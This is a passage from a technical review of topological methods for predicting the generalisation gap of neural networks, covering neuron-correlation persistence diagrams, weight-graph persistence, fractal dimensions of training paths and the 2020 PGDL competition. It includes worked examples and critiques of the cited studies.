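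Two neurons are at distance 0 if their activations are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and at distance 1 if they are uncorrelated. Suppose $u$ has activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images and $v$ has 0, 1, 0 and 3. Their correlation is 0.73, so their distance is 0.27. Multiplying all of $v$'s activations by 10 changes neither number. Rescaling ReLU neurons therefore doesn't change these distances, though it can change a norm to almost any value.

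The functional graph has one node for each neuron and an edge between every pair, with the distance as the edge's length. Two neurons can be close in this graph even if they are in different layers and no weight connects them. A neuron whose activation is the same on every image has no defined correlation with other neurons, so it is left out.

$d$ is not a proper distance, because the distance between two neurons can be larger than the sum of their distances to a third. If $u$ and $w$ are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.7 with $v$, the distance from $u$ to $w$ is 1, while the distances from $u$ to $v$ and from $v$ to $w$ add up to only 0.6. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, point out that this does not matter. The formula $\sqrt{1-(1-d)^2}$ turns $d$ into a distance without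 this fault and ranks all pairs of neurons in the same order, and only that order determines which components and loops appear.

### Components and loops

We join every pair of neurons whose distance is at most a threshold $r$, and fill in a triangle wherever three neurons are all joined to each other. At $r=0$ nearly every neuron stands alone. As $r$ grows, separate groups of neurons, called components, merge, and chains of neurons close into loops. A loop disappears once triangles cover it. Persistent homology records the threshold at which each component or loop appears (its birth $b$) and the threshold at which it merges or fills in (its death $d$). The pairs $(b,d)$ for components form the dimension 0 persistence diagram, and the pairs for loops form the dimension 1 diagram.

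Four neurons could be arranged like the corners of a square, with neighbours 0.4 apart (a correlation of 0.6) and opposite corners 0.7 apart (a correlation of 0.3).

| Threshold | What happens | Components | Open loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four separate neurons | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | The four sides appear | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | The two diagonals appear and triangles fill the square | 1 | 0 |

At 0.4, three components die by merging into the fourth, so the diagram for components holds three copies of (0, 0.4). The fourth component never dies, and researchers leave it out. The diagram for loops holds the single pair (0.4, 0.7). The loop's life is the difference, 0.3, and its midlife is the average, 0.55.

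The deaths of components are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the neurons. In the square, any three of the four sides form such a tree. High deaths in dimension 0 thus mean that even the closest links between groups of neurons are weak correlations.

### The first predictor

According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), Ciprian Corneanu and his co-workers first tracked LeNet, a small convolutional network, during training. They counted the open loops at each threshold. The threshold with the most open loops rose in the first passes through the data and fell back once the network began to overfit. The group proposed stopping training when this threshold started to fall.

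Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, then tried to estimate the size of the gap. For a diagram with $C$ loops they compute the average life and the average midlife,

$$\lambda=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}(d_i-b_i),\qquad \mu=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{b_i+d_i}{2},$$

and fit a linear predictor on networks with known gaps:

$$\hat g=c_1\lambda+c_2\mu+c_3.$$

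Subtracting $\hat g$ from the training accuracy gives the estimated test accuracy. (Their formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, but their text joins the most correlated neurons first, and the survey gives the distance as $1-|\operatorname{corr}|$.)

They trained AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and three plain networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They varied the learning rate and used 100%, 50% or 30% of the training data to produce different gaps. They also covered two other tasks, recognising facial muscle movements and labelling every pixel of a photograph.

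Averaged over tasks and networks, the average life of loops correlated with the gap at −0.76 and their average midlife at 0.82. Loops lasted longer and formed at smaller distances in networks that overfit less. Squaring the correlations suggests that average life alone explains roughly 58% of the variance in the gap and average midlife alone roughly 67%.

Corneanu and colleagues left out one trained network at a time and predicted its gap from the rest. On object recognition, the mean error was 8.45 percentage points, ranging from 4.92 for ResNet-18 to 15.26 for AlexNet. Using life alone gave a mean error of 11.86, and midlife alone gave 9.89. On the other two tasks, which use different performance scores, the mean error was 5.52 and 4.60. They also ran a test that left out a whole dataset at a time, and the table compares the two tests for the four architectures that went through both.

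| Mean error, percentage points | 2 conv. layers | 4 conv. layers | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network left out | 7.62 | 9.45 | 6.93 | 4.92 |
| SVHN left out | 10.94 | 10.73 | 8.01 | 11.09 |
| CIFAR-10 left out | 9.64 | 5.24 | 9.41 | 5.67 |
| CIFAR-100 left out | 4.79 | 22.46 | 10.93 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet part left out | 8.33 | 21.84 | 13.49 | 9.49 |

The average error across these four architectures rises from 7.2 to 10.5 points when the dataset is new. For the four-layer network, the error on a new dataset can be 22 points, which could make a good classifier look mediocre. The experiments did not hold out an architecture, so we don't know how well a fitted line would predict the gap for a new kind of network.

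Corneanu and colleagues say their predictions, with errors between 4.60 and 8.45 points, are as accurate as a labelled test set. That is hard to accept because the sampling error of an ordinary test set is so small. They also don't report the error of a predictor that guesses the average gap every time, so it is unclear how much the topology contributes to the 8.45-point result.

Three choices in the set-up make the results harder to interpret. The researchers kept only runs that scored above 50% and skipped cases with extreme gaps. This excluded networks that only memorise their training data, as Zhang and colleagues' network did with random labels, although they would be the obvious test of a method for detecting overfitting. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter when test performance stopped changing, so labelled test data influenced every network in a study meant to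 do without them. The effect on the reported errors may be small, but someone without a test set could not train networks this way.

### Sampling a large network

The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks is the computation needed to find loops. Deaths in dimension 0 need only a minimum spanning tree, which fast algorithms can find. Loops also need the triangles, whose number grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For example, 3,000 neurons have 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion triples. The textbook algorithm then takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of nodes, pairs and triangles. Corneanu and colleagues kept their networks below about 10,000 nodes by giving each convolutional filter one node, with the filter's average output over the image as its activation. Computing the summaries for VGG16 took 5 minutes and 15 seconds on one processor, not counting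 training.

Ballester and colleagues count every activation as a separate neuron and work with samples, because they put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, which can be less than 1% of a modern network. For each network, they record activations on 2,000 random training images and select 3,000 neurons, favouring active ones. A neuron's importance is the number of images on which it has the largest absolute activation in the whole network. At most 2,000 neurons can have an importance above zero, and the rest share a total probability of 1/2,001. Each sample therefore includes nearly all the important neurons and at least 1,000 others chosen at random. Unlike the distances, this selection depends on the scale of the activations, so rescaling a ReLU neuron can change which neurons are selected.

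They draw 20 such samples per network and compute the persistence diagrams of each, which gives 20 slightly different values for every summary. They combine these values into one number by bootstrapping, drawing 20 values with replacement 1,000 times and merging the results.

Their data come from the two groups of networks that the organisers of the 2020 competition made public at its launch. One has 96 VGG-style networks trained on CIFAR-10. The other has 54 networks trained on SVHN that use the Network-in-Network design, which inserts tiny fully connected networks between the convolutions. For each group, they fitted a linear predictor on half the networks and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this for five random splits.

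They compared six kinds of summary:

- the ten longest lives;
- the average life and midlife, as in 2020;
- the average birth and death;
- the average and standard deviation of births and deaths;
- persistence entropy, which measures how evenly the total life is spread over the diagram;
- the coefficients of a polynomial built from the diagram.

With squared and logarithmic versions this made eleven sets of inputs, and they tried each on components, on loops and on both. The three best for each group were:

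| Networks | Inputs | Diagrams | R² (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Averages and deviations, with squares | Components and loops | 0.56 ± 0.13 |
| | Averages and deviations, with squares | Loops | 0.43 ± 0.12 |
| | Averages and deviations | Loops | 0.37 ± 0.14 |
| Network-in-Network, SVHN | Averages and deviations | Loops | 0.93 ± 0.01 |
| | Averages and deviations | Components and loops | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
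| | Averages and deviations, with squares | Loops | 0.92 ± 0.03 |

The typical error is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the gaps on SVHN and two-thirds of it on CIFAR-10, where the predictor narrows the range but gives little information about any one network's gap. The 0.56 is also slightly optimistic, because Ballester and colleagues chose the best of 33 combinations using the same scores they report. That predictor has 16 inputs fitted on only 48 networks, and four of the inputs are always zero because every component is born at threshold 0. The four-input version that works best on SVHN reaches 0.37 on CIFAR-10. Ballester and colleagues' best results came second in both groups when compared with the competition's three winning measures.

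### Short-lived loops count

Users of persistent homology usually treat long-lived features as the real shape of the data and pairs with nearly equal birth and death as noise. If the diagonals of the square were 0.45 long instead of 0.7, its loop would live for only 0.05, and most analysts would ignore it. Ballester and colleagues conclude that the many short-lived loops, which lie near the diagonal of the diagram, carry much of the information about the gap. The ten longest lives and the polynomial coefficients were among the worst inputs, and persistence entropy, which gives long lives more weight, also did less well on SVHN. The best inputs describe where the whole cloud of pairs lies and how widely it is spread.

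Their explanation is based on redundancy between neurons. If two neurons have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, one is a linear function of the other, so the network does not need both. High deaths in dimension 0 mean that groups of neurons are only weakly correlated with each other, so the network has learned many different features. They argue that this increases its expressive power and should shrink the gap. They reason similarly about loops, where a late death means that neurons on opposite sides have learned different things, even though each resembles its neighbours.

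The last step of the argument is the weak one. Networks that can fit random labels already have more than enough expressive power, but it doesn't keep their gap small. The link between redundancy and the gap does have some independent support. *Neuronal Correlation* (2022), which uses no topology, reports that the generalisation error rises with the correlation between neurons. Persistence diagrams may therefore not be needed. The natural baseline would be a predictor based on the plain average correlation, but it isn't among the eleven sets that Ballester and colleagues tried.

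### Clusters by depth

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death, the networks formed distinct clusters by depth. The CIFAR-10 networks split into those with one convolutional block and those with three, and the SVHN networks into those with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers. Within each cluster, networks with higher average deaths and a smaller spread of deaths had smaller gaps, as the explanation predicts.

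Among SVHN networks of the same depth, the gap tends to shrink as average death rises, but when all 54 networks are pooled, it tends to grow. Anyone who used average death alone to choose between a six-layer and a twelve-layer network would tend to pick the wrong one. Martin and Mahoney found the same reversal with α on the competition's SVHN networks.

Some of the R² of 0.93 must come from the separation between clusters. Ballester and colleagues say that depth strongly influences the gap in these collections, and the diagrams separate the depths so cleanly that a regression with four inputs can identify a network's cluster and predict the typical gap for its depth. The paper doesn't report the R² of a regression on depth alone, or the R² within each depth, so we don't know how much of the score comes from anything else. The trend within each cluster is better evidence that the diagrams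 contain information beyond depth.

It may also explain a disagreement with the 2020 results. Corneanu and colleagues found smaller gaps in networks whose loops formed at smaller distances, meaning among more strongly correlated neurons, whereas Ballester and colleagues link smaller gaps to weaker correlations. The 2020 fits pooled four datasets, and differences between datasets could reverse a trend just as differences in depth do.

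Ballester and colleagues also rebuilt the diagrams using images from one class at a time, for the networks with the highest and lowest accuracy on that class. Most of these diagrams resembled the ones built from all the images, so an uneven mix of classes should not affect the method much.

### Pushing neurons apart during training

If weakly correlated neurons really make for a smaller gap, then training a network to have them should help. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each batch of images they take the most active 0.5% of neurons in every hidden layer and all the output neurons, compute the deaths $y$ of their components, and penalise low values. One version uses the sum and the other the average and standard deviation:

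$$\mathcal T_1=-\sum_y y,\qquad \mathcal T_2=-\tfrac12\operatorname{mean}(y)+\tfrac12\operatorname{sd}(y).$$

The penalty includes only the edges of the minimum spanning tree, so it acts on some of the strongest correlations and leaves the rest of the redundancy in place.

They retrained eight of the competition's VGG-like architectures on CIFAR-10. Without a penalty, test accuracy was between 67.2% and 68.5%. The first penalty raised it by 1.3 percentage points on average and the second by about 1.5. Penalising all pairwise correlations among the same neurons, or the squared size of the weights, raised it by only 0.3. Each penalty's strength was chosen from nine values using validation images, so the first two penalties' advantage doesn't come from extra tuning.

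The results are less clear for three fully connected networks trained on MNIST, where the researchers used all the neurons. The first penalty raised one network's test accuracy from 63.6% to 88.3%, but the ordinary weight penalty raised it to 87.8%, so the gain came from correcting a training run that had gone badly. Over all eleven networks, both topological penalties were significantly better than none, but not significantly better than the squared weight penalty. The experiment is still the strongest evidence that these correlations affect performance, since the researchers changed them and accuracy improved. They report only test accuracy, so we don't know whether the gap shrank.

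### Later tests

Researchers still cite the 2020 and 2022 studies as evidence that persistence statistics can replace a test set, for example in *HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting networks. But most of the later experiments use related ideas for other purposes.

Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, follow single networks as they learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime such as 197. The networks grok on this task, so the gap closes late and the moment is easy to see. The diagram is built from the numbers 0 to 196 instead of from neurons, with each number represented by the list of values that the network has learned for it. In a small transformer, the longest life of any loop stayed at about 0.08 while the network was only memorising, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as test accuracy rose.

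The longest loop is informative in this task because remainders run in a circle, which the network learns to reproduce. On MNIST, which has no such circle, Tang and colleagues saw no sharp change and no dominant loop. When they scrambled up to 10% of the training labels, the transformer still generalised, and the longest life in its learned representations had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with test accuracy over training. With 20% scrambled, it did not generalise, and the correlation fell to 0.08. However, the transformer's topology changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did, so it could not have served as an early warning. In a fully connected network, the two changed at about the same time.

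Correlation graphs of neurons have also been used to study language models. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed the correlations between the neurons of one layer while a model read a text. They used the whole table of correlations to predict the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it guesses each next word) on that text. They fitted a separate regression for each model on about 8,000 texts and tested it on 2,000 more.

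For GPT-2 and two other small models, R² was between 0.85 and 0.91, compared with about 0.4 when the inputs were the activations themselves. It was still above 0.6 with only the strongest 1% of the correlations, and similar graphs worked for models with up to 14 billion weights. So correlations between neurons contain a lot of information about performance, even in networks much larger than the image classifiers above. But the regression compares different texts for one model rather than different models, and it uses no persistence diagrams. Running the model on a text already gives the perplexity, so the regression is more useful for studying the model than for replacing a test.

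Barbara and colleagues (2024), whose work appears in the survey, object to the whole approach. They argue that activations depend too much on the dataset, so correlations between activations miss some of what the network itself has learned. They build persistence diagrams from the weights instead.

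## Does the topology of the weights or of the training path predict the gap?

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues built persistence diagrams from weights in *Neural Persistence* (2018), six years before Barbara and colleagues did. Other researchers apply the same mathematics to the path the weights follow during training.

### The weights as a graph

Rieck and colleagues treat each layer of a fully connected network as a separate graph, with a node for every neuron on either side of the layer and an edge for every weight. They ignore the signs and divide by the largest weight in the network, so each edge has a strength between 0 and 1. Then they add the edges one at a time, strongest first, and record the strength at which each group of neurons joins another. These strengths belong to the edges of the maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of edges that connects all the neurons without forming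 a loop. The neural persistence of the layer is

$$\mathrm{NP}=\sqrt{\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{tree}}(1-w)^2}.$$

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have edge strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first three edges connect all four neurons and the last would close a loop, so only the first three count towards NP, which is √(0 + 0.04 + 0.25) = 0.54. Dividing by √3, the largest possible value for four neurons, gives 0.31. A network's score is the average over its layers, and it is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

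On MNIST, networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation had higher neural persistence than plain ones. Rieck and colleagues also tried stopping training when neural persistence no longer rises, whereas the usual rule is to stop when the loss on held-back validation images no longer improves. On Fashion-MNIST, averaged over 625 settings of the two rules, their rule stopped training half an epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lowered test accuracy by 0.08 points. But a stopping rule only compares a network with its own earlier states, and Rieck and colleagues did not test whether neural persistence ranks different networks by their gaps.

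### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, found that neural persistence in deep networks contains little information beyond the variance of the weights. They shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps their values but randomises which neurons the large weights connect. This usually changed neural persistence significantly in the first layer, but in later layers the change was mostly below 0.02, no more than the variation between random seeds. The topology of those later layers therefore has almost no effect on their neural persistence.

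The spread of the values does affect neural persistence. For each of 72 combinations of architecture and dataset, Girrbach and colleagues trained 20 networks and fitted neural persistence as a linear function of the logarithm of the variance. R² was never below 0.93. The tree consists largely of each neuron's strongest edge. If most weights are small compared with the largest one in the network, even those strongest edges are weak, and every term $1-w$ is large.

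The variance of the scaled weights also works as a stopping rule. It stopped training one to two epochs later than neural persistence did, and test accuracy differed by less than 0.02 points. Rieck's group had tried a norm of all the weights as a simpler substitute. It never triggered a stop, so they concluded that neural persistence captures something more, but the variance result weakens that conclusion. Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with the original code and advice from Rieck's group, and they suspect that the networks were trained differently. On Fashion-MNIST, neither quantity separated networks with dropout or batch normalisation from plain ones.

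They also proposed a replacement, deep graph persistence, which standardises each layer's weights and follows connections through the whole network. It no longer tracks the variance, but it is no better for early stopping. Unterthiner and colleagues' 56 statistics already include each layer's weight variance, so neural persistence would probably add little to a predictor fitted on them.

### Distances between successive states

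Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, turn the weights of a fully connected network into a directed graph, reversing the edges of negative weights. They compute the graph's persistence diagrams after every batch, measure their distance from the previous batch's diagrams, and add up these distances over training.

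The running total correlated with validation accuracy at 0.89 on MNIST, 0.84 on CIFAR-100, 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on a set of news articles. When the fully connected network sat on top of frozen convolutional layers, the correlation was 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.42 on CIFAR-10. (The text claims that all the averages exceed 0.8, which contradicts the paper's own table.)

These correlations are weak evidence. A running total can only rise, and validation accuracy mostly rises during training too, so the two curves would correlate even if they were largely unrelated. Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues don't report a control. A natural one would be the distance between successive weight vectors, which also shrinks as training converges. They compare each network's curve with its own accuracy and do not predict the generalisation gap. The experiments took about seven days on a machine with 1.5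 terabytes of memory, although the networks were small.

### The dimension of a training path

A network's weights at any moment are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves this point step by step along a path. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) estimates the dimension of this path near the end of training, which measures how thoroughly the path fills the space around it. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, while a jagged path can have a fractional dimension between or above these. Formally, the path has box dimension $D$ if the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover it grows like $(1/\delta)^D$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

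Counting balls is hopeless in a space with millions of dimensions, but a minimum spanning tree gives the same number. Pick $k$ points at random from a set of dimension $D$. Neighbouring points are about $k^{-1/D}$ apart, and the tree has $k-1$ edges, so its total length grows like

$$E(k)\propto k\cdot k^{-1/D}=k^{\,1-1/D}.$$

On a line, extra points only divide the same length into shorter pieces, and the total stays constant. In a square it grows like $\sqrt k$. Plotting $\log E$ against $\log k$ gives a straight line with slope $m=1-1/D$, and therefore

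$$D=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

If the tree on 1,000 points is 2.83 times as long as the tree on 250 of those points, the slope is log 2.83 / log 4 = 0.75 and the dimension is 4. The name persistent-homology dimension comes from the link between spanning trees and persistence diagrams.

### Why the dimension should bound the gap

The argument begins by covering the path with small balls. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two weight vectors (the Lipschitz condition), all the weight vectors in one ball have nearly the same loss, and nearly the same gap. It is then enough to control the gap at the centres of the balls. For one fixed weight vector, the gap on $n$ training examples is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. Controlling it at $N$ centres at once costs a factor of about $\sqrt{\log N}$, and $\log N$ is roughly $D\log(1/\delta)$. The dimension thus takes the place that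 the number of weights has in classical bounds. Birdal and colleagues' version says that, for large enough $n$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w\in\text{path}}\big|\hat R(w)-R(w)\big|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(D+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the training loss, $R$ is the expected loss on new data and $B$ is the largest possible loss.

The constant $M$ is needed because the training data determine the path, so the centres are not fixed in advance. Nobody knows how large it is for a real network. The later *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (2024) derives several fractal bounds with one technique, but it also has to add information-theoretic terms for this dependence. A more basic difficulty is that real training takes separate steps, and any finite set of points has dimension 0. The slope estimates the dimension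 of an imagined continuous path, so experiments are needed to test whether it follows the gap of a real network.

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet and three smaller networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with various learning rates and batch sizes, and estimated the dimension of each training path from its last 200 to 1,000 weight vectors. Lower dimension correlated with higher test accuracy. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Kendall's τ between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. Adding the estimated dimension of recent steps to the training loss of a small network on CIFAR-10 raised test accuracy, mostly at learning rates where ordinary training did poorly.

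### Measuring distance by the losses

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a deep network can be enormous, which makes the bound useless. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, avoid it by changing the distance between two weight vectors to the average difference between their losses on the training examples:

$$\rho_S(w,w')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\ell(w,z_i)-\ell(w',z_i)\big|.$$

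Reordering a network's neurons can move its weight vector a long way without changing its losses, so this distance is zero. The rest of the method is unchanged. The resulting bound has no $L$, but its information term is more complicated.

They tested both dimensions on fully connected networks for MNIST and for predicting Californian house prices, and on AlexNet for CIFAR-10. They trained each network with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size, six of each, and recorded 5,000 more steps after convergence. The loss-based dimension had the higher granulated coefficient in every case. It raised the coefficient from 0.16 to 0.62 for the seven-layer housing network, but only from 0.81 to 0.84 for AlexNet.

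### The learning rate as a confounder

In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments and added two simple baselines, the norm of the final weights and the learning rate divided by the batch size. The table gives granulated correlation coefficients with the generalisation gap.

| Networks | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
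|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.79 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.07 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| 5 layers, housing | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

For the image classifiers, a ratio known before training starts ranks the gaps at least as well as either dimension. For the housing networks, the weight norm does better than both dimensions, but its correlation with the gap has the opposite sign from the classifiers, so a user would need to know which sign to expect. The loss-based dimension failed on AlexNet, where Dupuis and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.84. Several runs with high learning rates had very high dimensions and small gaps, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

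The granulated coefficient cannot show whether the dimension adds to what the learning rate already predicts about the gap. The learning rate sets the step size and so directly shapes the training path, and the dimension and the gap may be correlated only because both depend on it. Tan and colleagues therefore fixed the batch size, used regression to remove the effect of the learning rate from both the dimension and the gap, and correlated the residuals.

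For the five-layer MNIST networks, the Euclidean dimension then had a clear correlation with the gap only at the smallest batch size (0.63). At the other five, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.22. The loss-based dimension did best on the seven-layer MNIST networks, where the correlation stayed positive at all six batch sizes, falling from 0.82 to 0.30 as the batches grew. On the housing data, the correlation was significantly negative in seven of twelve cases, down to −0.82. Tan and colleagues correctly count these as cases that the learning rate doesn't explain, but in them a larger dimension goes with a smaller gap, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

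A test based on conditional mutual information gave similar results. For MNIST, 20 of 24 tests found no significant link between dimension and gap after accounting for the learning rate, though each test used only about 60 networks and could have missed a weak link. Most of the housing tests found a significant link, but the negative correlations suggest that it is often the opposite of the predicted one.

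Two further experiments produced gaps by other means. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels until they had memorised them, then continued with the true labels. This adversarial initialisation makes networks generalise poorly, so both dimensions should be higher for them. They were higher with AlexNet, but lower with a five-layer MNIST network and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the second experiment, they varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Neither dimension followed the gap. The Euclidean one followed test accuracy, which rose, fell and rose again as the network grew. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that would tell a user when to trust the dimension, and they suspect that the unmeasured information term sometimes dominates the bound.

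### The length and magnitude of the path

*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis, Birdal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the dimension with the total length $E$ of the spanning tree on the recorded steps. This solves the problem with finite sets, although the paper isn't presented as a reply to the critique. The bound applies to ordinary step-by-step training and grows with $\sqrt{\log(1+cE)/n}$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on $n$, plus an information term that still cannot be computed.

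Their other measure is based on magnitude, which is roughly the number of distinct points in a set at a chosen scale $s$. One finds a number $\beta(b)$ for every point such that

$$\sum_b e^{-s\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\quad\text{for every point }a,$$

and adds the numbers up. Two points at distance $\rho$ have magnitude $2/(1+e^{-s\rho})$, which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. Positive magnitude adds up only the positive $\beta$.

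Andreeva and colleagues started from networks that already fitted their training data and recorded 5,000 further steps for each of 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and graph networks, which here took MNIST digits converted to graphs. Each cell gives Kendall's τ between the measure and the gap, first when only the learning rate varies, then when only the batch size varies. All three measures use the loss-based distance.

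| Network and data | Dimension | Tree length | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 / −0.67 | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.67 |
| Swin transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 / −0.47 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.47 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST graphs | −0.28 / −0.26 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.46 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST graphs | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.48 / 0.97 | 0.73 / 0.97 |

The older dimension ranks the transformers' gaps in reverse order when the batch size varies, and it predicts the gap poorly for the graph networks. The new measures correlate positively with the gap in every case, on larger and more varied networks than in the earlier studies.

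The Swin row, however, is suspicious. Any measure that rises steadily with the learning rate at every batch size gets the same score on that axis as the learning rate itself, because the score depends only on how the gap responds to the learning rate. Three different measures score 0.69 on one axis and ±0.47 on the other, as one would expect if each simply rose or fell with the learning rate and batch size. Andreeva and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include either setting as a baseline, so their results don't answer Tan and colleagues' objection.

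All the path measures need a record of training, and a finished network doesn't contain one. For a network with 10 million weights, storing the weights from 5,000 steps takes about 200 gigabytes, which is why Andreeva and colleagues compressed the weight vectors of their transformers with random projections. Someone with the training data could resume training from the final weights and record a new path, but the measure would depend on the learning rate and batch size they chose.

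## Which measures ranked unseen networks best in the 2020 competition?

The path measures did not suit the NeurIPS 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), because an entrant's code received only a finished network and its training images. The organisers ran the code on networks the entrants had never seen, including some trained on datasets not used in the earlier rounds. Few other tests in this field separate designing a measure from scoring it so strictly.

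### Eight tasks

The organisers, Jiang and colleagues, trained 550 convolutional image classifiers and sorted them into eight tasks. The networks in a task share a dataset and a basic design but differ in hyperparameters such as depth, batch size and weight decay. All are sequential (they have no shortcut connections), and each fits at least 99% of its training images. The accuracy ranges below come from Mouton's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*.

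| Task | Stage | Design | Dataset | Networks | Training images | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 50,000 | 66.8–86.3 |
| 2 | Public | Network-in-Network | SVHN | 54 | 73,257 | 70.3–95.1 |
| 4 | Development | Fully convolutional, batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | 96 | 36,000 | 53.9–67.9 |
| 5 | Development | Fully convolutional | CINIC-10 | 64 | 36,000 | 25.3–66.7 |
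| 6 | Hidden | Network-in-Network | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 2,040 | 58.4–73.9 |
| 7 | Hidden | Network-in-Network with dense layers | Oxford Pets | 48 | 3,680 | 44.8–51.8 |
| 8 | Hidden | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 60,000 | 90.4–93.6 |
| 9 | Hidden | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 50,000 | 84.4–93.1 |

There is no task 3. Entrants could download the public networks. For the development tasks, they saw only a leaderboard score and could submit up to five times a day. The competition's CodaLab page, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), lists 14 July 2020 as the start of this phase and 22 October as the start of the final phase. The ranking depended only on the average conditional mutual information (CMI) score on the hidden tasks, reported on a scale of 0 to 100.

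The hidden tasks were also harder. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes with only 20 training images each, while every public and development dataset has ten classes and thousands of images per class. On Fashion-MNIST, the best and worst of the 64 networks are 3.2 points apart, so measures have to rank networks that are almost equally good.

The organisers allowed predictors fitted on other networks, but the 150 public networks were meant for debugging and were too few to fit a general predictor. Most of the published entries are fixed formulas with a few settings tuned by hand. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) relied most on automation in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*. They used the public networks to search for the best combination of simple measures and came eighth.

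Several older measures scored low on the two public tasks in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020). The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity that depends only on the architecture, scored 0 on both. The product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the output margin scored 1.5 on task 1 and 5.1 on task 2, and sharpness scored 1.8 and 15.9. When charlesmartin14 asked on the competition forum about the weak result on task 1, an organiser explained that sharpness had done well in the 2019 study because that study's networks were much like those of task 2.

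### The winner: compact classes and averaged images

Natekar and Sharma won with the product of two numbers. The first is the Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how badly the classes separate in a hidden layer. They pass a batch of training images through the network, record the activations at one layer and shrink them by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. For each class $i$ they compute the centre $\mu_i$ of its $n_i$ activation vectors $\mathbf a$ and their typical distance from it, $S_i$. The index compares the spread of two classes with the distance between their centres:

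$$S_i=\Big(\frac1{n_i}\sum_{\mathbf a\in i}\lVert \mathbf a-\mu_i\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \mathrm{DB}=\frac1\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_p}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of classes. Suppose a layer has one neuron, two cat images give it activations of 1 and 3, and two dog images give it 7 and 9. Each class has a spread of 1 and the centres are 6 apart, so the index is 2/6 = 0.33. If the cats were at 0 and 4 and the dogs at 6 and 10, the centres would stay the same but the index would double to 0.67. Multiplying every activation by 10 changes neither result, so the index is comparable between layers of different scale. Natekar and Sharma found that averaging over the other classes usually worked better than taking the maximum.

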